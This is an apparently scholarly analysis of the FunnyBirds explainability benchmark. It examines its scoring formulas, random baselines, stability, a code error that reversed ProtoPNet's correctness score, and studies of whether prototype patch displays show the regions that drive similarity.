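If we add 25 to every logit of the example network, the complete bird's logit becomes 35 and the cut-off becomes 1.75. The beak, with its drop of 1.5, becomes unimportant, and D at a threshold of 15% falls from 1 to 0.67. If we instead subtract 5 from every logit, the cut-off becomes 0.25 and the feet become important. $U$ then contains only the eyes, and D at a threshold of 8% falls from 0.5 to 0. The network, the image and the explanation are the same in both cases.

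The usual training loss does not constrain this offset, and two kinds of network may have quite different ones. Part of a gap in D or BI between ProtoPNet and a ResNet-50 could therefore come from the offset. Two methods that explain the same network share an offset, but the gap between their D scores still depends on it. At the original offset, an explanation that marked only the tail and wings would tie with the example explanation, each with a D of 1. If 25 were added to every logit, the D of the tail-and-wings explanation would stay at 1, while that of the example explanation would fall to 0.67. Dividing each drop by the drop after all five parts are removed would eliminate this dependence, since the offset cancels in both drops.

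### Does the explanation rank the parts correctly?

The single deletion score (SD) compares the order of the part importances with the order of the logit drops. It uses Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 when two orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

$$SD = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

For five parts without ties, $\rho = 1-\sum_j d_j^2/20$, where $d_j$ is the difference between part $j$'s two ranks.

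| Part | Rank by logit drop | Rank by importance | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wings | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Beak | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Feet | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Eyes | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squares add up to 4, so $\rho$ is 0.8 and the bird contributes 0.9 to SD.

Half of the lost 0.1 comes from the tail and wings, whose removal lowers the logit by 6 and 3 points. The other half comes from the feet and eyes, whose removal lowers it by only 0.4 and 0.1 and which count as unimportant under the 5% rule. Scoring by rank penalizes the two mistakes equally. When several parts have drops near zero, their order may be little more than noise, but an explanation still has to reproduce it to get a perfect score.

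Five parts can be ranked in only 120 orders, and $\rho$ can take only 21 values, spaced 0.1 apart. A random order scores 0.9 or better for about one bird in 24. A single bird's score therefore provides almost no information, and SD becomes informative only as an average over hundreds of birds.

Comparing only ranks avoids having to convert between scales, since logits are scaled differently in different networks and PI for a prototype is in different units from PI for a heat map. The arbitrary offset in the logits doesn't affect the drops, because they are differences.

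### Does the explanation change with the class?

An explanation can be generated for any class, including one the network did not choose. Target sensitivity (TS) tests whether the explanation fits the class it is for. If a bird shares its tail and beak with class A and its wings and feet with class B, the explanation for A should give more weight to the tail and beak than the explanation for B does.

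For each image, Hesse and colleagues pick two classes that each share exactly two parts with the bird, with no part in both pairs. Let $PI'$ be the summed importance of the pair shared with class A, and $PI''$ that of the pair shared with class B. Then

$$TS = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\big[PI'(A)>PI'(B)\big]+\big[PI''(A)<PI''(B)\big]\Big)$$

where the letter in brackets says which class the explanation is for. They use an image only if the network itself reacts as expected: removing the pair shared with A must lower A's logit more than removing the pair shared with B does, and the other way round for B's logit.

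Two further explanations of the example bird show the calculation.

| | Tail and beak | Wings and feet | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation for class A | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Explanation for class B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The tail and beak get more weight in the explanation for class A (0.65 against 0.50), and the wings and feet get more in the explanation for class B (0.40 against 0.20), so the bird scores 1. Yet the explanation for B gives more weight to the tail and beak, which class B does not have, than to the wings and feet, which it does. TS measures only whether explanations shift in the right direction when the class changes, not whether either explanation favors the right parts.

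The choice of classes also biases the test. There are three kinds of eyes but nine tails, so two classes are much more likely to share their eyes than their tail. In a random draw of 50 classes, about 12 of the other 49 share exactly two parts with a given bird. The eyes belong to the shared pair in nearly 60% of those cases and the tail in about 20%, so TS mostly tests parts that do little to identify the class.

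Both comparisons in the formula are strict, so a tie counts as a failure. A method that produces the same map for every class therefore gets a TS of 0, because its explanations for A and B are identical and both comparisons fail on every image. A TS of 0 can thus mean either that the explanation ignores the class or that it points to the wrong parts every time. One of the later part-prototype classifiers has a TS of 0. If ties counted as half, methods that ignore the class would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

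### The summary score, and what empty explanations earn

The mean explainability score (mX) averages the three properties that the six protocols measure. Hesse's team calls them completeness, correctness (SD) and contrastivity (TS):

$$mX = \frac{Com+SD+TS}{3}$$

At a threshold of 15%, the example bird has 1 for completeness, 0.9 for SD and 1 for TS, so its mX is 0.97.

Hesse and colleagues enter zero where a method has no score. LIME has no part importances, so it gets 0 for both SD and TS, and its completeness of 0.91 on the VGG16 network becomes an mX of 0.30. That mX reflects the two missing scores and should not be used to judge the explanations LIME does provide. Hesse and colleagues doubt that one score is enough to compare methods and say the benchmark is meant to show strengths and weaknesses.

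To judge any of these numbers, it helps to know what an explanation can earn without containing any information.

An explanation that assigns random importances to the parts scores about 0.5 on both SD and TS. Its importances agree with the drops as often as they disagree, so the rank correlations average zero, which corresponds to an SD of 0.5, and each TS comparison has an even chance of coming out right. With 500 test images, a random method's SD would fall between about 0.48 and 0.52 in 19 cases out of 20. An SD of 0.55 is therefore better than guessing, though not by much. An SD far below 0.5 means that the explanation tends to rank the parts backwards, which random importances can't do over 500 images. Either the explanation is systematically misleading or there is a mistake in the calculation.

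A random order is a weak baseline for SD, however. If a network relies most on the tail in nearly every image, a method that always returns "tail, wings, beak, feet, eyes" will score well without using the image. A uniform attribution map could also score well, because PI adds up pixels and would therefore rank the parts by size, and larger parts may well have larger effects on the logit. The average order of the drops across the whole test set would be a better baseline.

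An explanation that marks all five parts has a PC of 1, because preserving all the parts leaves the image unchanged. Its DC is 0.98, because with all the parts removed, the network's prediction matches the original class only by chance, one time in 50.

| Explanation | CSDC | PC | DC | D | Completeness | Plain average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every part | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
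| Marks no part | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The practical reason for giving D half the weight is that a plain average would give 0.75 to an explanation consisting only of "the bird", ranking it above one that includes some of the right parts and misses others. Under the original rule, both trivial explanations earn 0.5.

D is zero only if it counts just bird parts or if the explanation marks the background too. If the eight background objects from the earlier example are left unmarked, marking the whole bird would give a D of 0.8 and a completeness of 0.90. High CSDC, PC and DC values therefore need to be read together with D, and preferably with the average number of parts in P, which would show whether a method had marked everything.

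An explanation with random importances can thus reach an mX of about 0.5. It may score slightly higher, because the search for t can find a threshold at which random sets of parts score well by chance.

### How stable the scores are

Hesse and colleagues checked how much the scores vary when nothing of interest has changed. They applied two post-hoc methods, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient (which multiplies each pixel by its gradient), to VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In one check they trained each network a second time from a different random start, and in the other they compared the scores with those from the larger test set. The table gives the largest difference among the six combinations of method and network.

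| Score | Second training run | Larger test set |
|---|---|---|
| CSDC | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| PC | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| DC | 0.126 | 0.053 |
| D | 0.031 | 0.058 |
| SD | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| TS | 0.071 | 0.013 |
| mX | 0.039 | 0.009 |

They conclude that the benchmark is quite stable, which is fair for mX, but part of that stability comes from averaging. PC and DC each make up only an eighteenth of mX, so a change of 0.126 in DC moves mX by 0.007. When two methods are compared on a single protocol, their scores can fluctuate much more than the mX row shows.

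The vision transformer had the largest changes in mX between training runs, 0.035 and 0.039. The changes for the two convolutional networks never exceeded 0.023. Hesse and colleagues observe that the scores tend to change more when accuracy changes more, and suggest that networks with similar accuracy may have learned similar functions.

The changes in PC with the larger test set are harder to explain. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, PC was 0.94 and changed by 0.079. If the images were the only source of variation, a score of 0.94 measured on 500 images should be accurate to within about 0.02. A different choice of t on the larger set is one possible cause, since moving one part in or out of P can change the prediction for many birds at once.

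Neither check included a part-prototype classifier. The closest evidence comes from Opłatek and colleagues, who trained ProtoPNet three times with prototypes of different lengths and scored each model using its similarity maps. CSDC, PC and DC varied by 0.13 to 0.17 around their averages, while SD varied by 0.01 and TS by 0.07. These figures combine the effects of prototype length and the random start, and they come from a reimplementation of the benchmark whose scores Opłatek's team later replaced. They still suggest that a single ProtoPNet's scores for which parts it marks (CSDC, PC and DC) are much less repeatable than its score for how it ranks them (SD).

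## What ProtoPNet scored, and how a code error changed the result

In 2023, Hesse and colleagues ran the FunnyBirds tests on one part-prototype classifier, a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 base network. They trained it twice with the settings from the original ProtoPNet paper and kept the more accurate model, which classified 94% of the complete birds correctly. Removing a background object almost never lowered the model's logit by 5% or more.

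Its explanations did much worse, scoring 0.75 for completeness, 0.24 for SD and 0.46 for TS, which gives an mX of 0.48. Of the 24 combinations of network and explanation method in the study, only the three with LIME had a lower mX, and LIME gets zeros for the two scores it cannot produce. Hesse and colleagues concluded that ProtoPNet "has poor correctness and contrastivity".

### A ranking that ran backwards

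The SD of 0.24 is odd as well as low. SD is a rescaled average rank correlation, and undoing the rescaling gives

$$\bar\rho = 2\times 0.24-1 = -0.52$$

Random importances would not score this far from zero over 500 birds. ProtoPNet's explanations therefore contained a lot of information about the order of the parts, but in reverse. Reversing every ranking would have raised the score to 0.76.

Hesse and colleagues attribute the poor scores to badly placed boxes and to prototype matches that make little sense to people. Neither explains a reversal. SD compares the explanation only with the network, so it doesn't depend on whether a match makes sense to people. Badly placed boxes spread importance over the wrong parts, which should push SD towards 0.5. For SD to fall to 0.24, the boxes would have to consistently give the most weight to the parts the network used least. That is hard to reconcile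 with ProtoPNet's design, because the network computes the logit by adding up the same scores that fill the boxes.

Part size could in principle have reversed the ranking if the network relied mainly on small parts such as the eyes, because filled boxes give large parts more importance. The other possible cause was a mistake in the calculation.

### Replacing the boxes with similarity maps

Opłatek and colleagues suspected that ProtoPNet's scores were distorted because it was the only method in the study scored using filled rectangular boxes. In one of their examples, the box for one prototype fits closely around the tail, while the box for another covers almost the whole bird. The eyes lie inside the larger box and receive an importance of 333, when they should get 0 according to the similarity map.

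They proposed summed similarity maps instead:

1. Pass the image through ProtoPNet and take the similarity map of every prototype that belongs to the class (ten maps in their networks).
2. Multiply each map by its prototype's weight for the class.
3. Add the weighted maps together, location by location.
4. Sum the result over a part's pixels to get its part importance, PI.
5. Put a part into the set of important parts, P, if its PI is more than t per cent of the map's total.

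If $s_j(u)$ is the similarity of prototype $j$ at location $u$, the summed map for class $k$ is

$$M_k(u)=\sum_{j\in k} w_{kj}\,s_j(u)$$

where the sum runs over the prototypes of that class. In their worked example, the beak gets 488, the feet 371 and the eyes 74. The eyes fall below the threshold, and P consists of the beak, feet and wings.

Step 5 also changes the rule for P. A single large box can mark all five parts at any threshold, but when maps are summed, the parts share one total. At most three parts can then qualify at a threshold of 25%, and at most one at 50%.

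Opłatek and colleagues show a bird for which the boxes mark all five parts at every threshold from 1% to 50%. The summed map marks the feet and wings at 1% and 10%, only the wings at 25%, and nothing at 50%. The researchers consider the map's selection more reliable, but the tail and wings identify this bird, and the map never marks the tail. The boxes mark the tail only because they mark every part.

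Their case is stronger for rankings. For another bird, they list each part's rank by logit drop, by filled boxes and by summed maps:

| Part | Logit drops | Boxes | Summed maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Beak | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Eyes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Wings | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tail | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| SD for this bird | | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The tail is at opposite ends of the rankings given by the boxes and the logit drops, which accounts for 16 of the 26 points of squared rank difference. With the summed maps, the total squared rank difference is 10.

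The ProtoPNet part of the FunnyBirds code was not yet public when Opłatek and colleagues did this work, so they rewrote the experiment from the description in the paper and trained their own networks. They compared their map scores with the box scores that Hesse and colleagues had published. The two sets of scores differed in display, code and trained network, but Opłatek and colleagues credited the display with the whole rise in SD, at that point from 0.24 to 0.73.

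### The erratum

Hesse and colleagues later released their ProtoPNet code and the trained network. Opłatek and colleagues found what they call "a critical error" in the code, repaired it and ran the tests again. They then added their summed maps to the repaired code. An erratum at the front of their own paper gives the new scores, which replace their earlier comparison.

| Score | Boxes, released code | Boxes, repaired code | Summed maps, repaired code |
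|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CSDC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PC | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| DC | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| SD | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| TS | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Completeness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| mX | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The erratum does not include completeness or mX. The values for the repaired code come from applying the original formulas to the other scores. For the boxes, for example,

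$$mX=\frac{0.75+0.75+0.56}{3}\approx 0.69$$

The repair alone moved the average rank correlation from −0.52 to 0.50. SD rose by 0.59 between the first column and the last, with 0.51 coming from the repair and 0.08 from the summed maps. For TS, the repair contributed 0.10 and the maps 0.08. For mX, the repair contributed about 0.20 and the maps about 0.05.

Opłatek and colleagues write that their main conclusions still hold. They are right about the direction of the changes, since summed maps raise D, SD and TS and lower the other three scores, but not about the sizes. Their objection to boxes explains only about a seventh of the rise in SD, although it had seemed to explain nearly all of ProtoPNet's poor correctness.

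The maps also reduce over-marking only slightly. A D of 0.58 means that the boxes mark, on average, 42% of what is unimportant to the network, compared with 39% for the summed maps. Marking many parts raises CSDC, PC and DC for both displays, and their completeness is almost the same.

### What the error could have been

Opłatek and colleagues do not describe the error. They refer readers to an issue they opened on the FunnyBirds code repository and do not mention a reply. The news list on Hesse and colleagues' project page ends in February 2024 and contains no correction. The evidence for the corrected scores is therefore the erratum itself. The erratum is more credible because fixing the error weakened Opłatek and colleagues' own argument about boxes.

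CSDC, PC and D did not change after the code was repaired, and the change in DC from 0.92 to 0.93 could be due to one image and some rounding. These four scores depend on where the boxes are. SD and TS, which did change, also depend on the numbers inside the boxes. So the boxes were probably the same before and after the repair, and the error affected either the part importances or the way the code compared them with the network's responses.

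The new SD of 0.75 is also close to the 0.76 that reversing every ranking would have produced from the old 0.24. Reversing the comparisons in TS would have changed it from 0.46 to at most 0.54, and the repair gave 0.56. The code would produce roughly this pattern if it gave the weakest matches the most importance, for instance by filling the boxes with distances, which are small for good matches, instead of similarities. This explanation is a guess from the numbers, and the small mismatches suggest that the error was not a simple change of sign.

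The code fix also rules out large part boxes as the cause of the reversal, because it mostly corrected the order while the boxes stayed the same.

### How good is an SD of 0.75?

An SD of 0.75 means that the squared rank differences for each bird add up to 10 on average, as they do for the summed-map ranking in the table of ranks above. That ranking puts the eyes first instead of third and the feet third instead of first. A score of 0.75 is far better than guessing, but a user who wanted to know which part mattered most would still often get the wrong answer.

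Part size makes the score harder to interpret, because a uniform map could also score well if the network relies more on large parts. Scoring a uniform map on the released ProtoPNet would show how much of the 0.75 is due to part size, but the erratum doesn't include this baseline. Size can also lower a method's score. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that compares a whole image with a few stored training images per class, and suggests that the lack of an adjustment for part size may have limited the classifier's SD.

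### Which display is the explanation?

Whether to use 0.75 or 0.83 depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Opłatek and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoPNet's users traditionally see boxes, so a test of whether ProtoPNet misleads its users should score the boxes, including any that cover the whole bird. The similarity maps are relevant to whether ProtoPNet could support a better display than the one it comes with, and they show that it could.

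Summing the maps also discards the "this looks like that" explanation that makes ProtoPNet distinctive. A user looking at the sum cannot tell which prototype responded to the tail or which training image that prototype came from. The sum is a single heat map, much like the output of Grad-CAM, so it is suitable for comparing ProtoPNet with heat-map methods, as Opłatek and colleagues wanted to do.

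Filled boxes also don't match what users see. A user sees a box with a single score, such as 4 points for a tail match, but the benchmark gives 4 points to every pixel in the box. A box of 50 by 50 pixels therefore gets 10,000 points in total, and one of 150 by 150 pixels gets 90,000, even though both matches add the same amount to the logit. Dividing each match's points by the area of its box would fix this. The box around the whole bird would still be uninformative, but it would no longer outweigh the precise ones.

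Summed maps have a different problem. In the design of Chen and colleagues, only the largest value of each similarity map reaches the logit, but the summed map counts all of them. Suppose a prototype with a weight of 1 has a similarity of 6 at one grid location on the tail and 2 at each of six locations on the wings:

| | Tail | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| Importance in the summed map | 6 | 12 |
| Largest similarity after removing the part | 2 | 6 |
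| Drop in the logit | 4 | 0 |

The drops are calculated as if each location's features depended only on what is at that location. The summed map ranks the wings first, although removing them changes nothing. A box drawn tightly around the tail would give the right order. The similarity function makes this kind of error less likely, because it rises steeply only for very close matches, and the summed maps did score better than boxes overall. But that advantage was measured on one trained network and does not follow from the design.

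Both displays also come from enlarging the same coarse grid. Each cell of ResNet-50's final grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, which is probably larger than a bird's eye. On photographs of birds and cars, Xu-Darme and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's own visualisation method does not correctly identify the regions that produce its scores. ProtoPNet cuts its boxes out of the enlarged similarity maps, so this finding casts doubt on the maps as well.

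In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) report a result that supports the same conclusion. They changed images outside the regions that prototypes highlighted. In the transformer version of their classifier, the strength of the prototypes' responses changed by only 0.07 on the benchmark's scale, but the highlighted locations changed by 20.3. They attribute the change in location to "the inaccuracy of current prototype activation visualization methodologies". Two of them, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, also wrote the 2024 paper that recommended similarity maps as the more faithful display.

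The 0.75 score therefore better describes ProtoPNet as its users encounter it, while the 0.83 score is the one to compare with heat map scores. Authors should state which they use, because later work has not always used the boxes. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) calculate part importances in a way similar to the summed maps. They also point out that ProtoPNet was the only part-prototype classifier tested in both earlier papers.

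### The contrastivity verdict mostly stands

With the repaired code, TS is 0.56 for boxes and 0.64 for summed maps, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The explanations for two different classes still highlight the wrong parts almost as often as the right ones. The code error made Hesse and colleagues' conclusion about ProtoPNet's correctness wrong, but their conclusion about contrastivity needs only a small revision.

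Some of the weakness may come from the way TS works. As the formula is written, it compares amounts of importance and not shares. Take a bird that shares its tail and beak with class A and its wings and feet with class B:

| | Tail and beak | Wings and feet | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation for class A | 8,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Explanation for class B | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

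Each explanation gives the right parts a larger share of its importance than the other does. The tail and beak get 40% for A and 25% for B, while the wings and feet get 30% for A and 50% for B. But the explanation for A has a larger total, so it also puts more importance on the wings and feet (6,000 against 4,000). The second comparison therefore fails, and the bird scores 0.5. This can happen to any method whose maps differ in total from class to class. ProtoPNet's filled boxes are especially prone to it because their totals depend on the areas of the boxes as well as the strength of the matches. Converting the importances to shares before the comparison would show how much the differences in total affect the score.

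### Other base networks

All the corrected figures come from a single ProtoPNet with ResNet-50. Opłatek and colleagues also compared three base networks, but only in their own reimplementation and with networks they trained themselves. The erratum does not include this comparison with the repaired code. The figures are averages over three training runs with summed maps. The last row again uses the original formula for mX.

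| Score | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| CSDC | 0.58 ± 0.15 | 0.63 ± 0.06 | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| PC | 0.40 ± 0.13 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.36 ± 0.06 |
| DC | 0.66 ± 0.17 | 0.61 ± 0.10 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |
| D | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.01 |
| SD | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.49 ± 0.03 |
| TS | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
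| mX | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

VGG19 has a higher accuracy than ResNet-50 and practically the same mX, and ResNet-50's accuracy varied enough between runs to overlap with VGG19's. These results don't support very well the view of Opłatek and colleagues that ResNet-50 gives up some accuracy for more reliable explanations.

ResNet-50's explanations rank the parts fairly well, as measured by SD, but their TS is no better than guessing. VGG19 has the higher TS, but its SD is at the level of guessing. Opłatek and colleagues suggest that VGG19's smaller receptive field and ResNet-50's bottlenecks (layers that temporarily compress the features) contribute to this difference. A smaller receptive field could explain the higher TS, because each similarity score would depend on fewer distant pixels, but it should then improve VGG19's ranking of the parts too.

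The scores in this table should be read with caution. For ResNet-50, the reimplementation gave a PC of 0.40, while the repaired FunnyBirds code gave 0.84 with the same kind of display. CSDC and DC were also much lower in the reimplementation, and D was higher. A stricter threshold for P would have this effect, since it marks fewer parts. But it cannot explain all the differences, because SD and TS do not use the threshold and still differ by 0.10 and 0.14. The networks were also different, and Opłatek and colleagues lowered the learning rate every ten epochs (passes through the training data), while Hesse and colleagues lowered it every five.

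Running VGG19 and DenseNet169 through the repaired code would be an easy and useful check. If their SD stayed near 0.5, ProtoPNet's corrected score would apply to one base network and not to the design in general.

### The old figures are still in use

Wolf and colleagues list ProtoPNet's scores as 0.24 for SD and 0.46 for TS in their 2025 comparison. ProtoPNet's whole row matches the 2023 table. They report that SIC does better than ProtoPNet and another interpretable network on eight of nine explainability measures.

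The correction changes one of those results. SIC's SD of 0.72 is far above the uncorrected score of 0.24 but slightly below the corrected box score of 0.75, by about as much as SD can change between two training runs of the same network. It is clearly below the summed-map score of 0.83. SIC still leads in TS, at 0.95, either way.

Wolf and colleagues also classify ProtoPNet's explanations as unfaithful. They base this on mathematical requirements for attribution methods and on earlier work showing that a location in ProtoPNet's feature grid need not correspond to the same location in the image, so the code error does not affect their arguments.

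## Whether a prototype's highlighted patch shows the part it responds to

The scores in the previous sections add up all the prototypes of a class before comparing them with the network. A ProtoPNet user sees the prototypes one at a time, each as a pair of patches with a similarity score. A high SD doesn't guarantee that any single pair is right, because errors can cancel in the sum. One prototype's box might mark the tail while the prototype responds to the wings, and another might have the opposite fault. The part importances could still be correct, although both pairs would mislead the user.

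### What 1,000 displayed patches contained

Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches that their ProtoPNet had highlighted in test images and compared each with its prototype's patch. According to the part masks, both patches touched the same type of part, such as a beak, in 510 of the pairs. Of the test patches, 26.3% touched no part, and 18.5% contained four or five. They conclude that many of the prototypes are unlikely to mean anything to people.

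The check assumes that different types of part do not look alike to most people, so matching a beak with a wing explains nothing. Hesse and colleagues accept that this assumption is debatable for photographs but consider it reasonable for their simple birds.

Counting a pair as a match whenever the two patches touch the same part is lenient, because a patch that covers the whole bird matches any prototype patch that touches a part. If all 185 patches with four or five parts counted as matches, only 325 of the other 815 (40%) did. Chance also produces many matches. Two patches that each touch two randomly chosen parts out of five share at least one 70% of the time, and the match rate among the 737 test patches that touched any part was 69%. To tell how far 510 matches is above chance, we would need to know how many parts the patches usually touched, and which ones.

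The check also compares pictures without removing anything. If the box in the test image is on the tail and the prototype's box is on a wing, the network may treat the two as similar, or one of the boxes may be in the wrong place. Even when both boxes contain a beak, the prototype may be responding to the eyes next to it. A network can also classify well when the paired patches don't look alike. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, altered a part-prototype classifier so that it recognises bird species with 85% accuracy while displaying patches of cars as its prototypes.

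It is unknown whether the code error that Opłatek and colleagues found affected this check. The check needs only the boxes and the masks, and their repair seems not to have moved the boxes, so the result may be unaffected. But if the error confused strong matches with weak ones, and the patches were selected by strength, the 1,000 patches could be some of the network's worst matches. Repeating the check with the repaired code would show whether the error changed the result.

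### Removing the part that a prototype displays

Part removal can test a single prototype directly. For a prototype whose box encloses the tail, the test checks whether its similarity falls when the bird is rendered without its tail, and stays the same when the bird is rendered without a part outside the box. The table gives invented results for a prototype with a similarity of 5 on the complete bird.

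| Similarity without the tail (inside the box) | Similarity without the wings (outside the box) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | The prototype depends on the tail, as displayed |
| 1 | 2.5 | It depends on the tail and the wings, but the box shows only the tail |
| 5 | 1 | It depends on the wings, and the box is wrong |
| 5 | 5 | It depends on something else, or another match has replaced the lost one |

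The last row is ambiguous because ProtoPNet uses only the best match in the image. If the tail disappears and the wings match the prototype equally well, the similarity stays at 5 even though the box correctly marked the tail. The experimenter should therefore also record the similarity at the original grid location, which would fall in this case.

These measurements would also explain the logit drops in the benchmark. Let $s_j(x)$ be the largest similarity of prototype $j$ in image $x$, and $x\setminus p$ the same scene without part $p$. Since the logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum of these similarities, the logit drop splits exactly into one term for each prototype:

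$$f(x)-f(x\setminus p)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,\big(s_j(x)-s_j(x\setminus p)\big)$$

If removing the tail lowers the logit by 6, an experimenter could check whether the drop comes from the prototypes that display a tail or from those that display something else.

The test would require little extra work. SD already requires five renderings of each test bird, each with one part missing (2,500 images in total), and ProtoPNet computes every prototype's similarity when computing the logit, so the experimenter only has to save those similarities. A bigger obstacle is that some boxes touch no part, leaving nothing inside to remove, and others cover all five, leaving nothing outside. If boxes with four parts are also excluded, because they leave only one part outside for comparison, about 55% of the 1,000 patches would be suitable for the full test. For the others, removing each part in turn would still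 show what the prototype responds to.

No published study appears to have done this on rendered birds. The nearest evidence comes from two experiments on photographs. One changed the pixels outside a prototype's box, and the other deleted the pixels that a display marks as important.

### Changing only what lies outside the box

Sacha and colleagues built their spatial misalignment benchmark on the test photographs of the 200 bird species that Chen and colleagues used. For each photograph, they find the prototype with the highest similarity and draw its box. They then use projected gradient descent to change only the pixels outside the box, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that most reduces the prototype's similarity. They run 40 steps, with a maximum change of 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total. If the prototype depended only on what is in its box, these changes would not affect its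 similarity.

The benchmark measures the effect in four ways:

- Activation change (PAC) is the percentage by which the prototype's similarity falls.
- Location change (PLC) is the percentage of the area covered by the old and new boxes together that they do not share. It is 0 if the box stays in place and 100 if the two boxes do not overlap.
- Rank change (PRC) is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that match the image better than this one does.
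- Accuracy change is the difference between the classifier's accuracy on the original and altered photographs.

Janusz and colleagues list results for several classifiers, including two convolutional successors of ProtoPNet (TesNet and ProtoPool) and two part-prototype classifiers that use vision transformers in their tests (ProtoViT and InfoDisent).

| Classifier | PAC | PLC | PRC | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
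|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 21.7% | 1.3 | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| InfoDisent | 0.1% | 0.4% | 13.7 | 83.7% | 67.2% |

A search for damaging changes outside the displayed box lowers the similarity of ProtoPNet's best match by almost a quarter on average, so the match depends partly on pixels the box doesn't show. The similarity that remains suggests that much of the match does depend on the displayed area, or at least that the search's 40 small steps are too few to remove it.

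The PLC of 24% corresponds to a sideways shift of about 10 pixels for a square box 71 pixels wide, which is about the smallest square that can hold a tenth of a 224 × 224 image. The average would also be about the same if one box in four moved to a completely different place and the others didn't move, which would be much worse for the users who saw those boxes.

PAC depends partly on the formula that converts distance into similarity. In the woodpecker example from the first section, the head's score of 6.5 would fall by 23.7% if its distance from the prototype grew from about 0.04 to 0.08. With a flatter formula, the score would barely change. To investigate TesNet's low PAC, Sacha and colleagues retrained it without the training terms that set it apart from ProtoPNet, and its results barely changed. They suggest that its stability comes mainly from its different similarity function. TesNet's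 PAC of 3.4% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its features are seven times less sensitive to the surroundings than ProtoPNet's.

The similarity and box of InfoDisent's strongest prototype barely change, but the classifier's accuracy falls by 16.5 percentage points, the largest drop in the table. The search targets only one prototype, and the altered pixels evidently affect others. A well-aligned box for the strongest match is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the explanation.

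This benchmark differs from part removal in two ways. It changes nothing inside the box, so a prototype with the same similarity for every image would get a perfect PAC of 0. The search may also find patterns that don't occur in any real photograph. ProtoPNet's result shows that pixels outside the box can lower the similarity, but not that a woodpecker's wings contribute to a match displayed on its head. Rendering the bird without its wings would test whether they do.

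Sacha and colleagues also show that training can reduce the problem. They pass each image through the network a second time with everything outside a prototype's most active region masked, and penalise differences between the two similarity maps. They cover random rectangles in half of the training images as well. The benchmark results improved for all four types of classifier they trained, and ProtoPNet improved the most. The second pass increased training time by an average of 40%.

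### Deleting what the display marks

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, approached the problem from inside the patch. They asked whether the pixels that a display marks as most important really support the prototype's similarity. They compared four ways of choosing those pixels:

- ProtoPNet and ProtoTree enlarge the similarity map, although ProtoTree first sets everything except the best location to zero.
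- SmoothGrads averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ten in this study, and multiplies the result by the image.
- Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) starts from the similarity score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs at each step.
- A random map provides the baseline.

They blackened the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1% of the image, up to 2%, and measured the similarity at the original grid location each time. The table gives the average share of the similarity that remained, so lower values mean that the method found pixels that mattered more to the similarity. The first number in each cell is for the training photograph behind the prototype, and the second is for test photographs. All three classifiers use ResNet-50.

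| Classifier and photographs | Own display | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.98 |

On cropped birds, ProtoPNet's display is much better than a random map and not far behind PRP. On test photographs of cars, it is only slightly better than random, and ProtoTree's display is close to random for both birds and cars. Since PRP finds pixels that matter in the same networks, the problem lies in the displays. In one example from the supplement, Xu-Darme and colleagues reduced a prototype's similarity to about 15% of its original value by deleting the 0.3% of pixels that PRP ranked highest, while deleting pixels according to the enlarged similarity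 map had almost no effect.

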